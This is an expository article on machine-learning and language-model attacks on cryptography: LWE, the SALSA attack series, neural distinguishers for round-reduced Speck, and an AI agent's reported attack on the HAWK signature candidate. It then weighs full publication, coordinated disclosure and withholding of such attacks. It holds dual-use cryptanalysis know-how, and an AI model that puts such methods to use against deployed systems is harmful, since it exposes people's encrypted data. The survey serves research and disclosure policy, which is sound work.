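# Publishing machine-learning attacks on encryption: safe parameters, disclosure and withholding

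## Encryption parameters, attacks and the choice to publish

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break encryption, digital signatures and other cryptographic schemes. Researchers have begun to use machine learning for it in two ways. Some train a model on data that a scheme produces until the model helps them recover the secret, as in Meta AI's *Using AI to find post-quantum cryptography’s vulnerabilities* (2022). Others give a large language model the published literature and a computer and have it look for flaws in the mathematics. A weakness found either way can help a designer repair a scheme, but it can also help an attacker read or forge what the scheme protects. Whoever finds one has to decide how much to publish, to whom and when, and that decision depends a good deal on which version of the scheme the attack breaks.

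### Ciphers, public keys and signatures

A symmetric cipher scrambles data with a key that the sender and receiver share. The most widely used one is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2001. AES-128 uses a 128-bit key and applies a scrambling step, called a round, ten times to each block of data.

A public-key scheme lets two strangers exchange encrypted messages without already sharing a key. Each user publishes one key and keeps another private. Anyone can encrypt a message, or a fresh AES key, with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. For a digital signature, the owner signs with the private key and anyone can check the result with the public key, which is how a browser rules out an impostor website.

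*A brief introduction to lattice-based cryptography* (Stebila, 2023) sets out a form of the RSA signature that is simple enough to try by hand. The signer picks two primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, n = 33, along with a number e = 3. The signer also chooses a private number, d = 7, so that e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. To sign a message whose digital fingerprint is 4, the signer computes 4^7 and divides by 33, which leaves the remainder 16 as the signature. A checker computes 16^3, divides by 33, and gets back the remainder 4. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out d and forge signatures. The primes used in practice have 300 digits or more, and no published method can factor their product on ordinary computers in a reasonable time.

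Failure to find a good attack so far doesn't prove that none exists. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, points out that a public-key scheme needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without a secret trapdoor. People have found only a handful of mathematical problems that meet this requirement, and Green thinks too few researchers have worked on them, RSA included, for anyone to be certain that no good attack remains. Symmetric ciphers need no trapdoor, so their designers can make them as messy as they like.

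Beliefs that an encryption scheme is secure have a mixed record. After 25 years of effort, the best published attack on full AES-128 is only about four times faster than trying every key. SIKE had reached a late round of NIST's contest for new public-key schemes when researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

### Parameters and bit security

Most schemes come in several sizes. The settings that fix the size (key length, number of rounds and so on) are the scheme's parameters, and the deployed parameters are those used in real systems. To compare sizes, cryptographers take the base-2 logarithm of the work that the best known attack needs. Under the definition of *security strength* in NIST's glossary, a scheme has S bits of security if breaking it should take roughly 2^S basic operations.

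| Work | In decimal | Time at 10^12 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2^38 | 2.7 × 10^11 | 0.27 seconds |
| 2^64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 213 days |
| 2^128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1 × 10^19 years |

The time in the bottom row is nearly 800 million times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster would cut the 213 days to about five hours but would make no practical difference to 2^128.

Computations of around 2^64 operations are expensive, but people have done them. In 2017 researchers found two files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, an old hash function, which took about 2^63.1 operations. AQtive Guard's *Computational resources in cryptanalysis*, a security vendor's guide, prices the ordinary-processor part of the work at $142,350 at today's cloud rates, excluding another 100 years of graphics-card time.

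The 2^64 and 2^38 in the table come from a real case. HAWK was a candidate for a US signature standard, and in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) the company reported that its AI model had cut the cost of recovering a key at the smallest size, HAWK-256, from the first figure to the second. The underlying paper is less tidy. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), its table has no such pairing: it lists a fall from 2^62 to 2^38 under one way of counting and from 2^74 to 2^52 under another, and both are costs for a single call to a subroutine. At our imaginary speed 2^52 operations take 75 minutes, not a quarter of a second. So bit counts are estimates, and two reasonable ones for the same attack can differ by a factor of 16,000. (The real attack took a few hours on one server.)

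Key length is different from bit security. According to Crypto++'s *Security Level* page, 128 bits of security takes a 128-bit AES key but a 3,072-bit RSA key. RSA needs the longer key because factoring its modulus is much faster than guessing the key.

### Learning with errors

RSA would fall to a large quantum computer. Much of its replacement, known as post-quantum cryptography, rests on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Its formula is

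b = As + e mod q

Here s is a secret list of n numbers, A is a public table of random numbers with n columns, e is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. The attacker gets A and b and must find s.

In this example, q = 17, the secret is s = (3, 5), and the rows of A are (4, 7), (9, 2) and (10, 13).

- 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 47, which leaves 13; an error of +1 makes it 14.
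- 9 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 37, which leaves 3; an error of −1 makes it 2.
- 10 × 3 + 13 × 5 = 95, which leaves 10; the error here happens to be 0.

The attacker therefore holds b = (14, 2, 10) and knows that no error is larger than 1. Without errors, two equations would be enough to find the two unknowns in s. Solving the first two as if they were exact gives s = (5, 4), which is wrong because it produces 0 in the third row, too far from 10 for an error of at most 1 to explain. Regev, who introduced LWE, explains in his survey *The Learning with Errors Problem* why this gets worse with size. The textbook method adds and subtracts many equations, and the small errors accumulate until the result is useless.

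Guessing works on the toy example because it has 17 × 17 = 289 possible secrets, and only (3, 5) comes within 1 of all three values. With 512 unknowns, there would be about 10^630 possible secrets, too many to try.

The same toy example can encrypt a bit. A sender who has only A and b picks some rows at random, say the first and third, and adds them (mod 17) to get (14, 3) and 7. To send a 1, the sender adds 8, about half of 17, to the 7 and transmits (14, 3) and 15. To send a 0, the sender transmits (14, 3) and the unchanged 7. If the bit was a 1, the owner of s computes 14 × 3 + 3 × 5, which is 6 (mod 17), and subtracts it from 15 to get 9. Because 9 is closer to 8 than to 0, the owner reads the bit as a 1.

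Four settings fix how hard an LWE instance is.

The dimension n is the number of unknowns. The best algorithm in Regev's survey takes time exponential in n, so each added unknown multiplies the work.

The difficulty of the problem depends on how big the errors are relative to the modulus q. With no error, the problem is easy. If the errors were spread evenly over all 17 remainders, b would carry no information about s and even the owner couldn't decrypt, so designers look for an error size in between.

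The last setting is the kind of secret. Some systems use a binary secret, with every entry 0 or 1, and some use a sparse one, with most entries 0, because it reduces computation. The number of nonzero entries is the secret's Hamming weight. A low Hamming weight can greatly reduce the number of possible secrets. In dimension 128 there are 2^128 binary secrets, but only 341,376 have exactly three 1s. Meta AI's 2022 attack recovered sparse binary secrets in dimensions up to 128, while the company said industrial uses of LWE for computing on encrypted data have dimensions of 1,024 to 2,048 or more. The number of equations has little effect on security.

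Regev's main reason for believing that LWE is hard is a theorem that anybody who could solve typical LWE instances could also solve the worst cases of certain older problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. This is a strong result, but the argument still assumes that those lattice problems are hard. The deployed versions also don't use plain LWE. To keep keys short, they build A out of repeating patterns, and Regev's survey raised the possibility that the patterned problems are easier.

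In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits patterned blocks in lattice cryptography. The speed-up appears as each block grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US post-quantum standards for key exchange and signatures, keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that attacking the smallest versions of those standards this way would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations, far more than older attacks need. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) notes that browsers such as Chrome and Safari already use ML-KEM, and advises anyone running it to do nothing for now. The panel expects improvements to the attack, but whether they will reduce the number of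 operations needed at the deployed sizes is an open question.

### Which failures a patch can fix

A coding error in encryption software does not make the scheme itself unsound. Maintainers correct the code and users install the update, without changing the scheme or its parameters. Anthropic's model had earlier found errors of this kind in several major cryptographic libraries.

A mathematical weakness in a design affects every correct implementation, and patching the code can't remove it. Depending on how severe the attack is, the remedy may be longer keys or a different scheme. The HAWK attack still takes exponential time, and doubling the key size would restore the lost security, though short keys were much of HAWK's appeal. SIKE was broken at its full intended parameters, so the only remedy was a different scheme. Preneel (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, expects a large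 quantum computer to force the replacement of RSA and related schemes, but only a doubling of key length for symmetric ciphers.

Either change is slow once a scheme is in wide use, because both ends of every connection have to make it. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* puts the time at years for most organisations and "never" for some hardware. This is presumably why the CIRG panel wants systems built so that operators can replace a single scheme quickly.

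Researchers have shown some weaknesses only in reduced versions of an encryption scheme. Cryptanalysts routinely attack a round-reduced cipher, which has fewer rounds than the full cipher, to learn how much security margin the full one has. Anthropic's model improved the best attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128. The attack still needs about 2^89 operations, and the victim would first have to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, so nobody has to patch or replace anything.

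A result on a small version of a scheme can still matter for the full-size one. HAWK's designers had published HAWK-256 as a challenge instance, a deliberately weak size for people to try to break, and Anthropic ran its code on that size. But the flaw is in the algebra that all sizes of HAWK share. For HAWK-512, a size proposed for real use, the estimated computation needed for an attack fell from 2^150 to at most 2^108, which is still out of reach but far below what the designers had promised. The three extra rounds in full AES stop the attack on 7-round AES, whereas only the amount of computation required keeps the HAWK-256 attack from breaking the real scheme.

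### Dual use and the four positions

A result is dual-use here when the same information can be used for both repair and attack. The HAWK paper is a clear example because it identifies which algebraic structures escape the attack, which a designer needs to know for a redesign, and comes with working code that recovers keys.

Attackers can forge signatures only once they can break the signature scheme, so replacing it before then prevents the damage. But an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them after a break, and replacing the encryption scheme later doesn't protect the stored copies. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a December 2026 warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

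Researchers and companies have taken four positions on what to do with such results. Some would publish the method, code and proofs in full, because people come to trust a scheme when it survives attacks that everyone can study. Others would limit attacks to weakened versions and to sizes that no deployed system uses, so that designers can learn from them without anyone's messages being exposed. A third group favours coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can repair the weakness, then publishing after an agreed delay. A fourth would warn the public that a weakness exists and say what to move to, but keep the method secret, as Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did in a joint statement on 5 December about flaws in cryptography that protects the internet.

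One attack can satisfy several of these at once. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June 2026, published the full paper with code in July, and ran that code only against the challenge instance. It could do all three because nobody had deployed HAWK. When a scheme is already in use across the internet, researchers can no longer both publish in full and keep the method secret, and an agreed delay helps only if it is long enough for users to move.

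## How machine learning attacks encryption, and how far it has got

Specialised machine-learning attacks on encryption come in two families. In one, researchers train a neural network on LWE samples until its predictions reveal the secret. In the other, they train a network to recognise the traces that a block cipher leaves in its output when it runs for too few rounds. (A block cipher is a symmetric cipher, such as AES, that works on fixed-size blocks.) Neither family has broken a deployed scheme. The best result at ML-KEM's smallest size recovers secrets with 11 nonzero entries, while a real key has about 352. The block-cipher attacks have got proportionally further, and by 2021 they had reached 13 of the 22 rounds of a small cipher called Speck32/64.

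### Training a network on one secret

*SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first machine-learning attack on LWE. The attack takes many pairs (a, b) that share one secret s, where a is a row of the public table and b is the matching noisy value. It trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict b from a. If the secret is binary, b is the sum of the entries of a at the places where s has a 1, plus a small error, mod q. A network that predicts b better than chance must therefore have learned something about where the 1s are.

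The attacker recovers the secret one entry at a time by feeding the network special inputs. In the simplest version, every entry of a is zero except the i-th, which is a large number K. The correct b is then close to 0 if the i-th entry of the secret is 0, and close to K if it is 1. Another version adds q/2 to the i-th entry of an ordinary a and compares the predictions before and after. The prediction stays the same if the secret's i-th entry is 0 and changes by about q/2 if it is 1.

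In the last step, the attacker checks the guessed secret s by computing b − a·s for a batch of samples. If the guess is correct, only the errors remain, which had a standard deviation of 3 in these experiments, whereas a wrong guess leaves random remainders with a standard deviation of about 72 at the modulus used, q = 251. If the check fails, training continues. The attack often recovered the secret within one or two rounds of training after the network began to learn, and it doesn't require the network to become accurate.

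SALSA recovered secrets with three 1s in dimensions up to 128, and with four 1s below dimension 70. The run in dimension 128 took 46 hours and about 5 million samples. An ordinary computer could have tried every secret with three 1s in that dimension. The number of samples was also unrealistic. By the paper's count, an eavesdropper gets 768 samples from the smallest key in Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM.

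The main obstacle is the "mod q", which makes the sum start again from zero each time it passes q. Transformers are poor at this arithmetic. Without the "mod q", finding s would be ordinary linear regression. Wenger and colleagues tested this explanation in dimension 50, where they could normally recover secrets with at most four 1s. When they capped the entries of a at 40% of q, so that the sum wrapped around less often, they recovered secrets with 15.

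### Making the numbers smaller

An attacker can't limit the size of the entries in somebody else's public key, but combining rows can produce smaller ones. In the previous section's toy example, q was 17 and the secret was (3, 5). The first and third rows, (4, 7) and (10, 13), add up to (14, 20), and subtracting 17 from each entry gives (−3, 3). Their b values, 14 and 10, add up to 24, which becomes 7 in the same way. The new pair fits the same secret, because −3 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 6 and the error of +1 from the first row makes it 7. The combined row's sum of 6 stays below 17, whereas the third row's sum of 95 passed it five times.

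Lattice-reduction algorithms search for such combinations in hundreds of dimensions. Li (2023), in *SALSA PICANTE*, put this step before the training. PICANTE needs only 4n intercepted samples, or 1,400 in dimension 350. It draws random subsets of them, reduces each subset, and so builds up about 4 million training pairs. The accumulating errors limit how far the reduction can go. (PICANTE's authors also found a way to read the secret from the network's internal attention weights.)

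*SALSA VERDE* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2023) improved the reduction and extended the attack to sparse ternary secrets, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, and to sparse secrets with slightly larger entries. *Salsa Fresca* (Stevens, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) made the preprocessing 25 times faster and represented remainders as points on a circle, so that 0 and q − 1 are neighbours. Its attack reached dimension 1,024, the smallest in practical use for homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data.

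The table gives the main results, mostly from the history in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026). That history doesn't list a weight for FRESCA, so the table uses the weight that *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) reports for an improved version at the same dimension and modulus size.

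| Attack | Dimension | Bits in q | Highest Hamming weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA, 2022 | 128 | 8 | 3 |
| PICANTE, 2023 | 350 | 32 | 60 |
| VERDE, 2023 | 512 | 41 | 63 |
| FRESCA, 2024 | 1,024 | 50 | 17 |
| Alfarano and colleagues, 2026 | 512 | 41 | 75 |

The attacks have recovered high-weight secrets only when the modulus was very large. The errors stay at around 3 whatever the modulus, so they are tiny relative to a 41-bit modulus (about 2 trillion), and an attacker can combine many rows before the errors obscure the signal. ML-KEM's modulus is 3,329, which is 12 bits. With a 12-bit modulus, VERDE recovered a secret of weight 8 in dimension 256, and three years later Alfarano and colleagues recovered one of weight 14.

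### The 2024 benchmark

Most of these papers chose their own sizes, which made their results hard to compare with each other or with encryption in use. Wenger and colleagues instead ran four attacks using dimensions and secret types from two real applications, Kyber and homomorphic encryption, and varied the number of nonzero entries in the secret.

- The shortest-vector attack, or uSVP, builds a lattice whose shortest vector contains the secret and looks for that vector by lattice reduction alone.
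- SALSA appears with FRESCA's improvements and a new way to read off entries other than 0 and 1. The attacker increases the i-th entry of a bit by bit, and the slope of the network's predictions gives the i-th entry of the secret.
- Cool & Cruel starts with the same reduction as SALSA. This shrinks the later columns of the table but leaves the first ones as large as before. The secret's entries opposite the unreduced columns are the "cruel" ones, and the attacker guesses them by brute force. Linear regression then supplies the rest, the "cool" ones.
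- The meet-in-the-middle attack stores a table of partial guesses and looks for a match with fresh ones. It decides only whether the samples come from LWE or are random, so it doesn't produce the secret.

Each cell below gives the highest weight at which an attack succeeded and how long it took. The shortest-vector attack has no column because it recovered nothing in any setting, after running for more than 1,100 hours in each of the first two settings and more than 1,300 in each of the others.

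| Setting | Bits in q | SALSA | Cool & Cruel | Meet-in-the-middle (detection only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber, 2 × 256 entries | 12 | 9 (36 h) | 11 (28 h) | 4 (0.7 h) |
| Kyber, 2 × 256 entries | 28 | 18 (27 h) | 25 (53 h) | 12 (1.6 h) |
| Kyber, 3 × 256 entries | 35 | 16 (39 h) | 19 (34 h) | 14 (29 h) |
| Homomorphic, 1,024 entries | 26 | 10 (46 h) | 11 (32 h) | 9 (65 h) |
| Homomorphic, 1,024 entries | 29 | 10 (49 h) | 12 (32 h) | 9 (13 h) |
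| Homomorphic, 1,024 entries | 50 | 17 (29 h) | 20 (28 h) | 16 (16 h) |

Only the first row uses Kyber's real modulus. Among the homomorphic encryption rows, only the 26-bit one is within the limit that current guidelines set for 128-bit security with ternary secrets.

The hours assume that every step that can run in parallel does. For weight 9 in the first row, SALSA needed 3,216 processors for 28 hours, then 256 graphics processors for 8 hours. Cool & Cruel did better with 161 processors. These results are also the best of ten attempts at each weight. SALSA recovered one secret out of ten at weight 9 and none at weight 8, while Cool & Cruel recovered all ten at weight 7 and two at weight 11.

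Whether Cool & Cruel's record of 11 counts as a machine-learning result is debatable. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *TAPAS*, class it as an AI attack because it uses linear regression, while Alfarano and colleagues, an overlapping group, call it a non-ML attack. The second label seems more accurate, since most of the attack is brute-force guessing. By that standard, the neural record in this setting is 9.

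In its announcement to NIST's post-quantum mailing list, *LWE Attack Benchmarking* (Lauter, 2024), the team wrote that it recovers weight-9 secrets in 13 hours at the 29-bit homomorphic setting. That headline figure needs correcting, because in the benchmark's own results the 13 hours belong to the meet-in-the-middle attack, which recovers no secrets. The team was careful about the scope of its results, describing them in the announcement as "not yet general secrets but small, sparse secrets."

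The benchmark also tested the tool that cryptographers use to estimate the computing resources needed for attacks on LWE. For the meet-in-the-middle attack at the 26-bit homomorphic setting, the tool predicted that one run would take 0.9 hours, but it took 65 hours. The tool also predicted that the attack would need many repeats, but the first try usually worked.

### What limits the network

SALSA only recovered secrets with at most three nonzero cruel entries. Wenger and colleagues attribute this limit to the arithmetic described earlier. The network has to really learn remainders only when the sum contains more than three large numbers, because with three, b mostly wraps around q no more than once.

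The repeating patterns in Kyber's table A help the attacker somewhat. An attacker can rotate the reduced samples to line up the unreduced columns with the part of the secret that has the most zeros. SALSA trains one network for each of the 256 positions, which is why it used 256 graphics processors. Saxena and colleagues ran both attacks on plain LWE with 512 entries and a 12-bit modulus, where there is no pattern to rotate, and recovered secrets with weights of only 4 to 7. Rotation probably explains much of the difference, but it may not explain all of it because the two experiments used different types of secret.

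Alfarano and colleagues have since raised the limit from three cruel entries to eight. They trained on up to 400 million samples, compared with a few million in earlier work, and showed the network the same samples several times. They also replaced the linear regression for the cool entries with a stepwise version that finds the zeros one by one. Reliability improved more than maximum weight did. With 512 entries and a 41-bit modulus, they expect to recover 91% of secrets of weight 63, against 15% for VERDE.

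They also fitted a scaling law,

ln A = C − α ln D

where D is the number of training examples, counting repeats, and A is the number of guesses at the cruel entries before the right one turns up. With no repetition, α was 0.70, so doubling the training data cut the guesses by a factor of 1.6. With each sample repeated 50 times, α was 1.95 and doubling cut them by 3.9. The fit rests on a single secret, and making the network bigger didn't help.

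Preparing the data took about 42 million processor-hours, or roughly 4,800 years on one processor. The team found that synthetic samples, which mimic reduced ones, gave the same recovery rates and took about 1,000 processor-hours to make. Synthetic samples are useful to a researcher who has chosen the secret, but an attacker still has to reduce samples from the real key. The team suggests that pretraining on synthetic samples might reduce the computing time the attack needs.

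A bad random-number generator can help an attacker more than any of this. When Wenger and colleagues generated the public table with the standard C function `random`, SALSA recovered 256-entry secrets of weight 90 with a 12-bit modulus. Using `random` here is an implementation error that a patch can fix.

### Ignoring the remainder

*NoMod* (Bassotto, Franch and colleagues, 2025) avoids modular arithmetic. After lattice reduction, many of the sums no longer wrap around q, and for those samples b is a linear function of a plus some noise. NoMod treats the samples that do wrap as outliers and fits a line using robust regression, which gives little or no weight to points far from the rest. Rounding the fitted coefficients to whole numbers gives the secret. In *ML-based Attack on Module-LWE* (2025), Bassotto reports having earlier tried and failed to extract structure from the remainders with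 a Fourier-style transform.

NoMod takes much less computation than training a transformer. With 256 entries and Kyber's modulus, it recovered a binary secret of weight 7 on 16 processors, while VERDE had used 7,812 processors to recover one of weight 8. In the Kyber setting with two components of 256 entries, NoMod reached weight 6 in 40 hours. With three components of 128 entries, it reached weight 3.

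NoMod can also recover dense secrets, which the transformer attacks had not done, but only when other parameters make the problem easy. In its Kyber-style tests, it recovered dense secrets only up to about 120 entries. It recovered a dense binary secret with 350 entries, 175 of them 1s, in 17.5 hours, but with a 32-bit modulus. By the paper's estimate, the ordinary shortest-vector attack would need about 2^42 operations in that case, which would take a few seconds at the trillion operations a second used in the previous section.

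The NoMod paper presents other cases, where the estimated work for a shortest-vector attack is far higher, as evidence that NoMod goes beyond classical methods. For the weight-6 Kyber secret, the estimate is about 2^106. But the shortest-vector attack is a poor benchmark for a secret this sparse. Six nonzero entries among 512, each with four possible values, give only about 2^56 possible secrets, so trying them all would take far less work than 2^106.

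### The distance to a real ML-KEM key

ML-KEM-512 is the smallest version in NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024). Its secret has two components of 256 entries, so 512 in all. To produce each entry, the software in effect tosses three coins, tosses three more, and subtracts the second number of heads from the first. The result lies between −3 and 3, and it is 0 when the two counts match. The chance of a match is

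(1² + 3² + 3² + 1²) / 64 = 20/64

which leaves a chance of 44/64 that an entry is nonzero. Out of 512 entries, 352 should therefore be nonzero, with a standard deviation of about 10. The chance that the standard procedure would ever produce a key with 11 or fewer is about 1 in 2^773.

The benchmark used two coins instead of three, as the larger versions of ML-KEM do. Under that rule, a dense secret with 512 entries would have about 320 nonzero entries, compared with about 480 in ML-KEM-768 keys and about 640 in ML-KEM-1024 keys.

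The gap between these attacks and real keys is so hard to close because of the cruel entries, the parts of the secret opposite columns that reduction leaves unreduced. At ML-KEM-512's dimension and modulus, the benchmark's reduction left 388 of the 512 columns unreduced, and about 267 of the 388 cruel entries in a real key would be nonzero. SALSA can handle three nonzero cruel entries. The record is eight, set with a 20-bit modulus that left only 34 columns unreduced. Cool & Cruel would have to search up to 7^388 combinations, or about 2^1089. Li wrote in 2023 that PICANTE did not threaten NIST's proposed standards, and nothing in the later papers changes that.

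The attacks come closer to threatening homomorphic encryption, because some proposed schemes use sparse secrets. Wenger and colleagues mention one with 64 nonzero entries in dimension 16,384. The benchmark's best result has 20 nonzero entries, which isn't hopelessly far from 64, but its dimension of 1,024 is sixteen times too small.

### Recognising a cipher from pairs of outputs

The second family of attacks began with Speck32/64, the smallest of a set of lightweight ciphers from the US National Security Agency. It has a 64-bit key and encrypts 32 bits at a time, in two halves of 16. Each of its 22 rounds rotates the left half by seven places, adds the right half to it, and XORs the result with a round key. It then rotates the right half by two places and XORs it with the new left half. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.

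In differential cryptanalysis, a much older method, the attacker has the victim encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how that difference changes. The round key cancels out when the two are compared, because it is the same for both messages. In *AI VS Cryptanalysts*, Gerault shows the difference that the neural attack uses, a single bit in the left half. The rotation moves that bit to the top of the half, where the addition has no higher bit to carry into. After one round the two messages therefore differ in exactly the top bit of each half, whatever the key. From the second round on, carries make the resulting difference depend on chance, but some differences remain more likely than others for several more rounds.

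Gohr (2019), in *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, presented a network that learns to detect this unevenness. The training examples are pairs of outputs from a round-reduced Speck. In half of them the two inputs differ by the chosen bit, and in the other half they are unrelated. The network has to classify each pair, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. In Gohr's paper of the same year, the network slightly outperformed a classical calculation based on how likely each output difference is.

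| Rounds of Speck32/64 | Neural distinguisher | Classical calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 61.6% | 59.1% |
| 8 | 51.4% | 51.2% |

The 51.4% at eight rounds looks useless, but an attacker can combine the scores of several thousand pairs. (Other cryptanalysts later matched the network's accuracy without a neural network.)

A distinguisher alone does not recover a key, so the attacker guesses the last round key and uses it to undo the last round on a batch of pairs. A correct guess produces genuine Speck output with one round fewer, which the network scores higher than the more noise-like result of a wrong guess. Gohr's search also uses how a wrong key's score depends on its difference from the right one, so it can choose better guesses after a few trials.

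The 11-round attack extends a seven-round distinguisher at both ends. The attacker can pass the first round without extra computation, an ordinary differential path covers the next two, the network covers the next seven, and guessing the last round key undoes the eleventh. (*Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) gives the distinguisher as eight rounds, but that would make the total 12.) The attack took computation equivalent to about 2^38 encryptions. Gohr published the code as *deep speck*, with trained networks for five to eight rounds and settings for a practical 12-round attack.

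*Conditional Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to 13 rounds. The extended attack takes 2^48 time, succeeds about one time in five, and needs 2^29 items of data. A 32-bit block has only 2^32 possible values, so the victim would have to encrypt about an eighth of them. Much of the improvement came from better classical techniques used alongside the neural network.

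Other papers study different ciphers. *Improving Differential-Neural Distinguisher Model For DES, Chaskey, and PRESENT* (2022) extends the distinguishers to three older or more specialised designs. *Improved Differential-neural Cryptanalysis for Round-reduced Simeck32/64* (2023) describes the first practical attacks on 16 and 17 rounds of Simeck32/64, a relative of Speck that has 32 rounds. The 16-round attack almost always succeeds. The 2025 paper on Simon and Simeck combines neural networks with a variant of the method in which one input is a rotated copy of the other with chosen bits changed. None of this work covers all the rounds of a cipher.

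### Language-model agents

A language-model agent, such as the one Anthropic used on HAWK and seven-round AES, works from the published mathematics and tests its ideas in code. Unlike both families, it is not trained on samples from the target.

The HAWK result is also more reusable. The method applies to every key, and anyone who reads the paper can use it, whereas Saxena and colleagues point out that a SALSA attacker has to repeat the whole process, including preprocessing, for every new secret. Publishing SALSA's code therefore gives an attacker a computationally demanding procedure that works only on unusually sparse keys, while publishing an agent's argument may give away the entire attack.

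Progress is also harder to predict. HAWK's estimated security fell in a single paper, whereas designers could follow the SALSA papers as the weight at a 12-bit modulus rose gradually from 8 to 14 over three years.

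## The case for publishing attacks in full

Designers could follow SALSA's progress because the team published every step. People who favour full publication want researchers to publish all attacks this way. Nobody has proved that RSA or ML-KEM is secure, so the best reason to trust either is that capable people have tried to break it in public and failed. If people who find a weakness keep it secret, users go on relying on a scheme that insiders know is weak. Public review also catches false claims about both attacks and defences. As a small example, anyone who reads the SALSA team's own benchmark can see that the 13-hour figure the team announced in 2024 belongs to a different attack.

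### Kerckhoffs's principle

The view goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who in 1883 published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must stay secure even if an enemy steals its design. Only the key has to stay secret, and an army can replace a stolen key much faster than a stolen design. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system being used".

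Kerckhoffs was telling designers what to assume, so an army could follow his advice and still keep its design secret. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that secrecy can help, because an attacker first has to find out how the system works. They object to relying on it, because it gives designers false confidence and decades of experience suggest that closed systems end up less robust.

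The principle is also about designs, whereas the dispute here is about attacks. Hall and colleagues offer two further arguments for publishing attacks. They argue that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, so suppressing a paper doesn't stop someone else from finding the flaw, and that designers of other systems can't avoid a mistake they don't know about. Both are good reasons to publish eventually, but neither determines when. Hall and colleagues also report that security researchers generally prefer staged disclosure to immediate release and expect an attack paper to offer a remedy or some wider insight.

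### What published attacks did for lattice schemes

NIST chose its post-quantum standards through an open competition in which teams submitted designs, and rivals and outside researchers tried to break them. The competition depended on published attacks. NIST learned from them that candidates such as SIKE were unsafe, and the surviving teams used them to decide how large their parameters should be.

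The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) traces one such correction. In 2010 a paper proposed encryption based on LWE in dimension 256 and estimated that breaking it would take about 2^150 operations. Over the following years, many attack papers each removed a few bits from such estimates, and together they showed that dimension 256 fell far short of the promised security. FrodoKEM, a later scheme that builds on the 2010 proposal, therefore uses much larger dimensions, starting at 640.

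Published attacks changed the structure of Kyber too. Its predecessor, NewHope, used a single large patterned block. In 2017 Kyber's designers chose several smaller blocks instead, citing researchers' progress against lattice problems as structured as NewHope's.

The blog also gives two examples of false security claims that outsiders corrected. FrodoKEM's designers had made an official claim about its smallest version, but an outside paper showed that if people send 2^40 messages (about a trillion) to one public key, a large attack that is feasible today will decrypt one of them. The designers renamed that version "ephemeral FrodoKEM" and replaced it with a revised one. The other example is about the theorem that ties typical LWE instances to worst-case lattice problems. In 2021 the cryptographer Chris Peikert highlighted a claim that the theorem already applies at dimension 1,460. Two years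 later a paper by Joel Gärtner identified the mistake, and Gärtner's own full proof needs a dimension well above 10,000. ML-KEM's largest dimension is 1,024, so the theorem offers no direct guarantee at the sizes people use.

Daniel J. Bernstein wrote the blog post to argue against letting websites use ML-KEM without an older scheme as backup, and he picked examples that make lattice cryptography look fragile. Still, the growth in dimensions and the FrodoKEM revision are on the public record.

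This kind of review has no natural end. The blog lists two general speed-ups of lattice attacks from late 2025, and a February 2026 paper that uses the patterned blocks in ML-KEM to reduce the work of attacking it by a few more bits. Surviving years of public attack is good evidence that a scheme is secure, but the attacks may still improve.

### The American disputes of 1977 to 1981

In the 1970s it was unclear whether American researchers could publish such work at all. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes a letter that Joseph Meyer sent to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in 1977, shortly before a symposium on cryptography. Meyer warned that presenting the papers might expose the speakers and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. He gave only a home address but turned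 out to work for the National Security Agency. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the work at issue included a talk on public-key cryptography by Martin Hellman and other Stanford researchers.

The institute went ahead. Some professors presented their students' papers so that the universities would have to back them legally, and the government did nothing. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own. The episode left open whether a conference talk could count as an arms export. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the arms rules were unconstitutional where they required private researchers to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. They thought a narrower review system with proper safeguards might be lawful. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, disputed that the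 existing rules were unconstitutional but accepted that they were ambiguous and needed clarifying.

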